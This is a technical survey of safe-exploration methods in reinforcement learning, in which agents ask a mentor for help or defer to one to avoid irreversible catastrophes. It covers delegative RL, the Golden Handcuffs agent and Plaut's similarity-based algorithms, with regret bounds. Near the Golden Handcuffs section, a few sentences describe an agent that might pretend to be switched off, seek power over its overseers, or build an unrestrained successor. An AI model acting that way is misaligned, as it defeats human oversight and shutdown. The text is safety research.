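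Asking a mentor for help works only because the mentor knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose an action leads to a trap in one environment and is the only way to a high reward in another, and neither the agent nor the mentor can tell the two apart beforehand. No method of asking for help can then guarantee a good result. Kosoy concludes in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that what the designers and the mentor already know about the world limits what anyone can guarantee.

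Human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise, as Kosoy points out. It can therefore be difficult for designers to write all this knowledge into the agent's prior, but a mentor can pass it on one decision at a time.

### A mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy calls this approach *delegative reinforcement learning*. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state. The environment is one of N fully observed MDPs with finitely many states and known rewards. It never resets, and some states may be traps.

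The mentor must be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state it meets two conditions:

- It never takes an action that lowers the value obtainable in the long run.
- It takes some optimal action with a probability above ε, where "optimal" means best for an agent that looks far enough ahead.

Long-run value is an expectation, so an action can count as safe even if it carries a risk that no other action would reduce. The first condition therefore keeps the mentor's excess risk at zero, but the mentor's absolute risk can still be high.

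Otherwise the mentor can perform quite poorly. In a bandit where every arm is safe, a mentor who picks arms at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of arms. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would lose the same share of the reward forever. To have vanishing regret, the agent has to learn from the mentor what is safe and then outperform the mentor.

Kosoy's earlier post required the mentor to choose the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced this stronger requirement with the two conditions above.

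### Acting only as the mentor might

Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both an environment and a mentor, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the environment. The agent gives the hypotheses equal weight at first and then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts an optimal policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If the mentor has some chance of taking the action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
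3. It updates the weights on the next state and, if it delegated, on the mentor's choice.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. If it drops the one it drew, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check resembles the expanding safety envelope, except that the agent infers which actions are safe from what the mentor might do.

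Suppose an agent has three levers that pay 0.3, 0.6 and 1 per pull. One lever is faulty, and pulling it ends all future reward. The mentor knows which one and tosses a coin to choose between the other two. At first the agent can't pull any lever itself, because each is faulty under one of the three hypotheses. If lever 1 is the faulty one, its requests might go like this:

| Request | Lever the mentor pulls | Levers that may still be faulty |
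|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the first request, the agent knows that lever 2 is sound. If it then draws the hypothesis that lever 3 is faulty, it pulls lever 2 itself. If it draws the hypothesis that lever 1 is faulty, its best action is to pull lever 3, which might be fatal, so it asks again. Each further request has a 50% chance of revealing which lever is faulty. Once the mentor has pulled lever 3, the agent pulls it every time and earns 1 per step, while the mentor averages 0.8.

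As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it is safe. The agent can take an unsafe action only after dropping the true hypothesis. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the probability of dropping it is at most η(N − 1). Ville's inequality gives a slightly looser bound, ηN, for each environment separately, since the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/N. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of η = 0.1%, the agent's chance of ever taking an unsafe action is at most 1% in every environment on the list.

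An agent that never dropped hypotheses would avoid even this risk. But it could then keep asking the mentor about a useful action for a very long time, because of a far-fetched hypothesis under which the mentor would never take that action.

### Bounds on regret and on requests

Regret also includes the reward the agent loses while learning. Kosoy proves that the average regret over the N hypotheses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most a constant C times the sum of four terms. Here γ is the discount rate, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose.

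| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | Dropping the true hypothesis |
| τ / T | Recoverable mistakes whose effects last beyond an interval |
| √[(1 − γ) × T × ln N / η] | Following a wrong hypothesis while learning from rewards |
| (1 − γ) × T × ln N × (1/ε + A) / η² | Delegating to a mentor who may choose a worse action |

A low threshold η makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis but more dependent on the mentor. The average probability that it delegates more than K times is at most

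C × [ηN + ln N × (1/ε + A) / (K × η)].

The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the agent information. Suppose the agent delegates because its chosen action failed the check. The hypothesis it drew has a weight of at least η and assigns a probability above ε to the mentor taking that action. Other hypotheses, also with a weight of at least η, assign it zero probability. Seeing what the mentor does therefore helps the agent tell these hypotheses apart. The agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it can delegate only a limited number of times before little uncertainty is left.

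Kosoy's proof gives an explicit limit on the expected number of delegations:

ln N / [η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))].

With ten hypotheses, a threshold of 0.1% and an ε of 10%, the limit on delegations is about 61,000. Strictly, this limit applies to an idealised version of the algorithm that learns the truth whenever it would otherwise have dropped the true hypothesis. The limit can be very loose, since the lever example needed only three requests. But reducing the limit on unsafe actions from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the limit on delegations by ten.

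With the best choices of η and T, the normalised regret falls in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the agent looks further ahead, while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that looks 10,000 times as far ahead has a tenth of the regret per step but needs about ten times as many delegations. The designers must set η and T in advance for a particular discount rate, so an agent set up for one horizon does not automatically improve if it runs longer.

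### The factor N

These results are averages over a uniform prior. Kosoy converts the average regret into a bound for every hypothesis by multiplying it by N, as with any average over N equally weighted environments. With the best choices of η and T, the worst-case bound is

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Suppose the designers expand the list from 10 hypotheses to 100, and ε, A and τ stay the same. N⁶ grows by a factor of a million and ln N doubles, so their product grows by a factor of two million. The bound scales with the fourth root of that product, so it becomes about 38 times as large. To return the bound to its original value, 1 − γ has to shrink by a factor of two million.

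| | Average over the list | Every environment on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on N | (N² × ln N)^(1/4) | (N⁶ × ln N)^(1/4) |
| Growth of the bound from N = 10 to N = 100 | 3.8 times | 38 times |
| Reduction in 1 − γ needed to restore it | 200 times | 2 million times |

If the agent previously had to look a million steps ahead, it now has to look 200 million steps ahead to keep the same average bound and two trillion to keep the same worst-case bound. A list of 100 hypotheses is short, since seven independent yes-or-no questions about the environment already produce 128 hypotheses.

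Ville's inequality directly limits the chance of an unsafe action in each environment, so that chance does not need this conversion. The extra factor of N applies to the whole regret, which includes lost time and recoverable mistakes. A designer who cares only about traps therefore gets a much better worst-case guarantee than the regret bound provides.

Both kinds of regret bound are upper limits, and Kosoy expects other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. Kosoy leaves the constant C unspecified. It cancels when designers compare two lists, but they can't calculate a particular agent's regret without it.

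### When the mentor falls short

Kosoy acknowledges that the requirement on the mentor is unrealistic for humans, because it assumes the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe. An agent that learns safety from such a mentor would be of little use against dangers that people can't handle. *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the 2019 paper, mentions a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the mentor could not prevent alone, as in the example of the reactor code.

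Another extension covers *corrupt* states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable, for instance because someone has tampered with the channel between them and the agent. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that could lead from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one, and that good actions that avoid corruption are available. The agent then achieves the same rate of regret however the mentor behaves in corrupt states. Since the mentor would never tamper with the channel, the agent learns not to either.

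A mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from the agent. If the agent has half built a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't understand reactors, the mentor's next action could be disastrous. One proposed remedy is for the mentor to keep a diary that explains each plan as it develops. If the mentor would never build a reactor without a written explanation, an agent limited to actions the mentor might take would also have to write one.

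The restriction to finite MDPs also matters. Suppose an agent collects one packet of seed a day for as long as it likes, then sows everything. Only one of the two kinds of seed grows, and the harvest is proportional to the share of good seed. The mentor knows which kind is good and when to sow. But a single wrong packet makes little difference, so the mentor tosses a coin each day to choose the kind, and together these choices halve the harvest. The agent can't learn which seed is good from the mentor or from the field until after sowing, when it is too late. A mentor can therefore meet natural versions of both conditions without making the problem learnable. A finite MDP excludes this case because its state would have to record how many packets of each kind the agent has, and that number has no upper limit.

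A human mentor will also be uncertain about the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a mentor who acts well according to beliefs that may be wrong. If the agent's prior treats these beliefs as calibrated, meaning that things the mentor considers 90% likely are true 90% of the time, the agent's performance approaches the best possible under the mentor's beliefs. The guarantee is then relative to the mentor's prior. If the mentor is 99% sure that a valve is safe to open and the benefit outweighs the remaining doubt, the agent will learn to open it. The risk is 1% under the mentor's beliefs but 100% if the valve is unsafe. The result is still useful in practice because the agent gains the mentor's knowledge without anyone having to write it down as a prior.

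### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a prior over every computable environment and maximises expected reward, like AIXI. It doesn't require a short list of environments or a model of the mentor. Unlike AIXI's, its prior includes environments where rewards can fall to −L, a large negative number, even though true rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

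After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives a probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p × (L + 1).

With L at 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring the expected value down to −1.

One or more mentors, either people or trusted AI policies, provide the exploration. At step t, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent does the following:

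1. If even the best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, it lets a mentor choose the action. This is the safety override.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen call the policy that chooses these actions the optimising policy.

The random handovers become rarer but longer. With a γ of 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance at the millionth step of starting one that lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is in control about 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, this share falls to about 4%.

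Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. For any s > 0, the expected number of the first T steps at which the agent falls short of the best mentor by a fixed margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + s). The comparison covers every mentor whose chance of selection isn't negligible. It starts from the agent's current position, so it disregards past mistakes. A separate theorem provides the protection against irreversible mistakes.

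### Why maximising an average can protect every environment

The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise from the history up to and including the latest action. For a large enough L, the optimising policy never triggers such an event before a mentor does. The argument has four steps:

1. For each environment in the prior, there is a fatal twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and gives a reward of −L at every step afterwards.
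2. A program for the twin needs only k extra bits, for recognising the event and switching to −L. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, so the twins together always have a share of at least 2^(−k) of the agent's belief when the event first happens.
3. An action that triggers the event therefore has an expected value of at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−k). If L is at least 2^(k + 1), this is below −1.
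4. The optimising policy acts only if its best action has an expected value above −1, so it never chooses this one.

Ebtekar and Cohen state the condition as L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E, and C is a constant that accounts for everything else in the construction.

As with any fatal twin, observations before the event can't provide evidence against these twins, so their combined share stays above the limit whichever environment is true. The argument therefore holds after every possible history. The optimising policy has zero probability of being the first to trigger the event in any environment the prior includes.

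Unlike the bound for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this guarantee doesn't get worse as the prior weight of the true environment decreases.

The agent still maximises an average under a prior, but the designers have chosen the prior so that L is large enough to outweigh the small weight of the twins, and the average therefore reflects this danger. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also used the threat of permanent low reward, in that case to keep an agent to a chosen policy. The Golden Handcuffs prior uses it to discourage all simple unprecedented actions, and mentors set the precedents.

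For a catastrophe that meets the condition, the agent's risk in each environment is the probability that a mentor triggers it first. The designers still have to bound that probability, including in situations the agent helped create.

If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is also a simple event, so the agent never takes such an action. But a program that predicts what a human mentor would never do could be very long, and L would then have to be correspondingly large.

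### The cost of a large L

Each extra bit needed to describe the catastrophe doubles the required L. If K(E) + C is 50 bits, roughly the size of six characters of ordinary text, L has to be 2^50, or about 10^15. A rule of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, would need an L of about 10^301. As with the pessimistic agent, designers can't calculate the required setting for a catastrophe they haven't thought of.

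A larger L makes the safety override more frequent. For the expected value to fall to −1, the agent must give a probability of at least 1/L to a negative reward, averaged over the steps ahead with the discount weights. (For this purpose, an environment that stops producing rewards counts as giving a negative one.) But the true environment never gives a negative reward, so each of these predictions counts against the hypotheses behind it. If the true environment has prior weight w, the expected total of these probabilities over the whole run is at most ln(1/w) / (1 − γ). Each override uses up at least 1/L of this total, so the expected number of overrides is at most

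L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99 and w at 2^(−100), the total is about 6,900. The limits are then:

| K(E) + C | Smallest sufficient L | Limit on the expected number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^9 |
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^33 |

At a billion steps per second, 8 × 10^18 steps would take about 250 years. No human mentor could choose that many actions.

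The true number of overrides may be far below this limit, but it can't be small. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the optimising policy can trigger an event for the nth time only if

n × [log₂(n + 1)]² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C).

This inequality applies even to the trivial event "the agent has chosen an action", which happens at every step. Suppose a program for the trivial event is 30 bits shorter than one for the catastrophe, and the designers make L just large enough to cover the catastrophe. For the trivial event, the right-hand side is then 2^30, so mentors must choose roughly the first 2.4 million actions. If the difference is 40 bits, they must choose roughly the first 1.2 billion.

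A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the guarantee's error terms grow with L². With an L of 10^15, a single mentor and the same w, the bound on the total squared shortfall is no better than the trivial one until the agent has taken more than 10^97 steps. The agent might perform well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### What the override cannot prevent

Like AIXI, the Golden Handcuffs agent is uncomputable. Restricting the theorem to events that a program can recognise quickly would allow a computable version, but that version would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate the agent, since some research links their success to a similar bias towards simple explanations. They have not tested this, and they say experiments are needed to show whether designers can find a workable balance between safety and performance.

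As with the pessimistic agent, the theorem applies to useful events too, so the optimising policy may not be able to go beyond its mentors by, for example, being the first to cure a disease. More capable or adventurous mentors would set more precedents, but someone would have to establish that these mentors were safe.

Another weakness is that the optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so its plans can be unrealistic. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent designed to ignore its own off switch. That agent has no reason to protect the switch, but it may learn that people expect the switch to work and will scrap any machine that keeps running after they press it. It might then pretend to be off, or try to gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own estimates trigger the override, so a mentor can take over when something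 unexpected goes wrong.

That protection ends if the agent builds a successor without the same restraint. The override returns control of the original agent to a mentor, but the mentor may have no way to stop the successor.

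## Asking a mentor for help when the guarantee must hold in every environment

Delegative reinforcement learning and the Golden Handcuffs agent both need a prior over environments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues instead assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. With this assumption, they limit the agent's risk relative to the mentor's in every environment of a very large class.

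### Surviving as often as the mentor

At each of T steps, the agent receives an input, which is a list of n numbers, such as the measurements of a spot on an X-ray. The number n is the input's dimension. The agent then either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who chooses for it. The mentor always chooses the same action for the same input. The inputs and payoffs may depend on what has happened so far, so the environment may be adversarial.

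Each payoff is again the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so their product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but seldom how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's, both calculated for the inputs the agent met. If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent with probability 98%, the regret is about 0.01. Subtracting the probabilities themselves would be too lenient when the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.01% risk at each step almost never survives a million steps, so the difference would be close to zero even for a reckless agent.

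If the expected regret is at most 0.01 and the mentor never errs, the agent's catastrophe risk is at most 1%. Plaut and colleagues set two requirements:

- The expected regret for the whole run must go to zero as T grows, even for the worst combination of payoffs and mentor.
- The share of steps at which the agent asks must also go to zero.

An agent that always asks meets the first requirement, and one that never asks meets the second. The difficulty is to meet both.

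Even when an agent meets the first requirement, its total regret cannot shrink during a run if the mentor always takes the safest action. An agent with a longer horizon must therefore be more careful from its first step, so its designers have to set it up for a particular horizon T. When the horizon is unknown, the usual remedy is to restart the agent repeatedly, doubling the period each time. But the regrets from these periods add up, so the total no longer goes to zero, and it stays small only if the first period is long.

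### Why an agent that seldom asks can fail

Without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, no agent can meet both requirements. The proof uses a simple environment in which the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the payoffs never change:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections.
2. Toss a fair coin for each section to decide which action is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1, and the mentor always takes it.
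3. Let the wrong action's payoff be 1 at the edges of the section and fall steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. L limits how fast payoffs can change with the input.

The agent learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one section. In every section where it has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. It loses L/(4f) on average when it guesses wrong.

With few sections, the agent could ask once in each and know everything. With as many sections as steps, wrong guesses would add so little regret that the total would stay near L/8. The proof therefore uses f = √(Q × T) sections, where Q is the expected number of questions. The table gives rough results for a million steps with L = 1.

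| Questions | Sections | Sections where the agent never asks | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | At least 99% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | At least 97% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | At least 90% | 32% |

In the first row, a wrong guess has an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 495,000 wrong guesses, while the mentor would survive every time.

The theorem is that worst-case regret is at least proportional to L × √(T/(Q + 1)). If the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, T/Q grows without limit, and the agent's chance of survival in the worst environment goes to zero. The coin tosses act as a prior, so the average regret under them is a lower bound on the worst-case regret.

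The decline can be extremely slow. In this example, the agent's chance of survival depends almost entirely on the ratio T/Q. An agent that asks T^0.9 questions satisfies the second requirement, but its rate doesn't fall to one question per 100 steps, as in the last row, until T reaches 10²⁰. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all horizons, but it is much less alarming for an agent that asks often over a realistic horizon.

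### Similar inputs and simple mentors

Two assumptions together restore the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues call the first one *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Copying what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as asking again. For example, if the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

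If the mentor always takes the safest action, this assumption follows from a more familiar one, that each action's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving from x to x′ changes the payoff of m(x′) by at most L times the distance between them. At x′, m(x′) is at least as safe as m(x). Moving back to x changes the payoff of m(x) by at most the same amount, so the original assumption holds with 2L in place of L.

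The coin-toss environment satisfies this assumption, so similarity alone is not enough. This environment is hard because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The second assumption is therefore that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple in one of two senses.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. Suppose the mentor orders further tests for every spot larger than some cutoff, which the agent doesn't know. Whether a single spot gets tests depends on the cutoff, but under no cutoff does the smaller of two spots get tests when the larger doesn't. The class of cutoffs therefore has a VC dimension of 1. In the environment with the coin tosses, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with the horizon.

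The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time, while keeping the answers consistent with some policy in the class. For a class of 1,000 policies, it is at most nine, because a learner can follow the majority of the policies still possible, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For cutoffs on a continuous scale, it is infinite, because the adversary can keep choosing an input inside the range where the cutoff may still lie and declaring the learner's answer wrong.

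A finite Littlestone dimension is enough by itself. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be *smoothed*, which means that the adversary chooses a probability distribution under which no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. When σ is 0.1, a range that covers a millionth of the scale has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, so the adversary can't keep aiming at an ever narrower gap around the cutoff.

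These are the same conditions that make online learning possible when mistakes are not catastrophic. But the similarity assumption is still necessary. Without it, every action other than the mentor's could have a payoff of zero, so a single mistake could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible for some classes with a finite VC dimension, even with smoothed inputs.

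### Following a policy, but asking about unfamiliar inputs

The agent first needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. It gives them equal weight and then, in outline, does the following at each step:

1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and notes which action this policy would take.
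3. It finds the nearest recorded input for which the mentor took the same action. If this is further away than a threshold, or there is none, it asks the mentor and records the answer. If not, it takes the action.

Updating the weights with Hedge, a standard method, limits how often the agent differs from the mentor. The distance check limits the loss from each difference. The total regret is roughly the product of the two.

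With one input dimension and a million time steps, the recommended settings are a p of 10% and a threshold of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the regret, for a total of 0.01. It asks roughly 100,000 questions, nearly all of them from step 1 of the algorithm. At most about 10,000 of the questions concern unfamiliar inputs.

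In general, regret grows no faster than T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. Both go in the right direction, but the exponents depend heavily on the number of input dimensions:

| Input dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Regret over a million steps | Steps needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
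| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.29 | 10²² |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |

When inputs have ten dimensions, the agent asks at 72% of steps, and the limit on its regret still allows a catastrophe risk of about 40% with a perfect mentor. These figures grow with dimension because the agent needs a past answer near every input it may meet, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. An X-ray image has far more than ten dimensions unless someone first reduces it to a few measurements.

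In these formulas, the fraction of steps at which the agent asks the mentor equals the square root of the regret, in any dimension. When the regret is 0.01, the agent asks at 10% of steps, and when it is 0.0001, at 1%. With more dimensions, the agent only needs a longer run to reach either figure.

These numbers show how the bounds scale, but a designer can't use them as limits for a real agent because the true bounds also grow with L, the dimension of the policy class and 1/σ. The number of questions also depends on how widely the inputs are spread.

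### A case with known constants

Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, with explicit constants, for mentors whose action changes only a few times as a single numerical input increases. It works even when an adversary chooses the inputs and the cutoffs where the action changes, which shows that a finite Littlestone dimension isn't always necessary. Whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general without smoothing is an open question.

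The agent divides the scale into g intervals of equal length. It asks the mentor once in each interval it visits and repeats the answer there. After it has used an interval T/g times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, the mentor has a single cutoff, T is a million, L is 1 and g is 20,000. Each interval initially has a length of 0.00005, and the agent splits it after 50 uses. Only the interval that contains the cutoff can produce mistakes, since the mentor's answer is the same throughout every other interval. The first 50 mistakes cost at most 50 × 0.00005, or 0.25%. After each split, the cost of a mistake halves, so the total can't exceed

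0.25% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.5%.

The agent asks the mentor for help at most once per interval. It starts with about 20,000 intervals and creates at most 40,000 more by splitting, so it asks on at most about 6% of steps. Its chance of survival is at most half a percentage point below the mentor's.

The guarantee weakens quickly if payoffs change faster. With an L of 100, the same settings allow up to 50% extra risk. To bring that back down to 0.5%, the designers would need ten times as many intervals, and the agent might ask roughly 600,000 questions.

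### Irreversible decision processes

The regret in this model compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent met, so it does not count the harm done when the agent's actions lead to worse inputs than the mentor would have faced. The model also gives the agent no task beyond avoiding catastrophe.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues address both problems for MDPs with traps, no resets and possibly infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor now start from the same state but run separately. If the mentor reaches "heaven" and the agent reaches "hell", the agent's regret is almost the full reward for the run.

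Their theorem limits both the regret in reward and the number of questions to roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. The mentor's policy must again come from a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smoothing. The similarity assumption now concerns what happens next. In any state, copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to almost the same distribution of next states as the mentor's own action would, measured by total variation distance.

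The proof converts one problem into another in three stages. With one dimension and a million steps, and with constants and logarithms left out, they work as follows:

1. Start with a learner that sees the correct action at every step, and let it learn only from randomly chosen questions instead. With 31,600 such questions, it makes about 32 mistakes.
2. Add the distance check, with a threshold of 0.001. The mistakes then cost at most 32 × 0.001, or about 0.03 in total.
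3. Apply the same agent to the MDP. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the total from the second stage, or about 32,000 points out of a possible million.

The third stage needs no change to the agent. The payoffs can represent the probability of avoiding any chosen set of next states, so an agent that does well for all possible payoffs must move between states almost as the mentor does. If the probability of being in a worse state than the mentor is at most 0.03 at every step, the expected loss is at most 0.03 points per step. An average loss of that size could come from a small loss in every run or from a 3% chance of spending the whole run in a trap.

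With the second stage alone, the agent also asks fewer questions than with the earlier algorithm. Over a million steps, the exponent gives about 32,000 questions instead of 100,000 with one dimension, and about 530,000 instead of 720,000 with ten. But with one dimension, the limit on regret is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. To reduce it to 0.01, the agent needs 100 million steps, though it then asks at only 1% of them.

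Kosoy's agent can learn to outperform its mentor, while the new theorem guarantees only that an agent will match its mentor. But Kosoy's result requires finitely many states, so an agent that runs long enough can ask the mentor about every one of them.

The smoothing condition is more restrictive than it may appear, because it excludes environments in which each action leads to a single predictable state, if infinitely many different states can occur in this way. For those environments, the guarantee requires a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension. The agent must also observe the whole state. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with a set of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

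### When no mentor is available

An organisation that runs many agents may be unable to provide a mentor for each. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy and receives a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to be beneficial for one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

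If L is 2, committing at a distance of 0.5 from the familiar input loses at most 1 point on average. The agent can therefore learn from small losses before it risks large ones, as it could with the boiler dial. The proposed algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its results so far haven't shown that committing is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret per step goes to zero, but the bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

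Two other theorems limit what the agent can achieve. For some reward functions, an agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret if the average distance of the inputs is infinite. And if every input lies at distance T, no agent can guarantee vanishing average regret. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or 1 − L × T at that distance. Committing once could then lose about L × T points, while always abstaining could forgo T points. The agent can't tell which case it is in without committing, so it faces the same choice as with a fatal twin.

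This guarantee concerns expected reward, so it isn't a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also assumes that abstaining is always safe.

In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) return to the case with an expert. Their agent classifies inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution. For each one, it either pays for the expert's answer or guesses and receives no feedback. The agent aims for low regret, so it weighs errors against the expert's fee instead of treating them as catastrophes to avoid.

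### Trading a prior for a measure of similarity

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian methods require a prior that includes the true environment or something close to it, and an agent that can calculate or approximate its posterior. The calculation is easy for a short list of environments, but few real problems come with one. Their own agent needs no model of the environment, can handle a continuous, unbounded range of inputs, and doesn't need to know L or σ.

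Because it never sees payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The bounds for a single run therefore hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption, including ones the designers haven't thought of. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar advantage.

The objection about computation applies to their algorithm too, because it has to go through its whole list of policies at every step. In the example with one dimension and a million steps, the list may need up to 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 10²⁸ if it is 5. Faster methods exist for ordinary online learning, and Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can adapt them.

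Relying on a mentor invites an objection similar to the one about the prior, because the designers must name a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and the mentor must be consistent. A doctor who judges the same X-ray differently on different days doesn't follow any policy of the required kind. Naming such a class may still be easier than describing the environment, since a mentor's rule for ordering tests can be simple even if the disease is complex.

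The similarity assumption matters most because it removes the environments that make a uniform bound so restrictive. The lifetime limit on untried actions came from a class in which a harmless-looking action might be fatal. Here the agent takes an action only if the mentor took it for a nearby input, and the assumption excludes environments where the small difference between those inputs makes the action fatal. In Bayesian terms, the designers have given those environments a prior probability of zero.

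If they are wrong, the guarantee fails badly. Suppose ignoring a spot is safe up to 3 mm but carries a 10% risk of catastrophe just above that size. The agent's policy class still limits it to roughly 100 mistakes over a million steps, but each mistake now carries up to a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 0.01%. At 10% each, the chance of surviving 100 mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The agent would get no warning, because it never sees the payoffs. It can learn from the mentor's answers where the correct action changes, but not how dangerous the wrong action is there.

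Plaut and colleagues answer that size in millimetres would then be the wrong way to describe the spots. A better description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, so the agent would ask about the second one. The agent doesn't have to construct this description if it can get the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant one it has recorded. But whoever supplies that distance must already know which small differences matter. Existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs might provide such distances, but it is an open question whether those distances satisfy the assumption.

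The agent can run without knowing L, but the bound on regret is proportional to L, so designers who can't put a limit on L can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 100%. They might estimate L by asking experts how quickly danger can change from one case to the next. An engineer may be able to answer that for the pressure in a boiler. For a new drug or unfamiliar software, where a tiny change can turn a harmless action into a disastrous one, an estimate of L may be as hard to justify as a prior.

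The guarantee is also limited by how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues argue that a mentor for high-stakes work should almost always be safe, and that if no such mentor is available, it may be better not to use an agent for that work.

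## Estimating each risk from tests on sampled environments

The guarantees so far come from proofs, mostly about idealised agents. Designers can also run a finished policy in test environments and count the catastrophes. The count can put an upper bound on the policy's prior-relative risk, but it provides much less information about worst-case risk.

### Drawing environments from the prior

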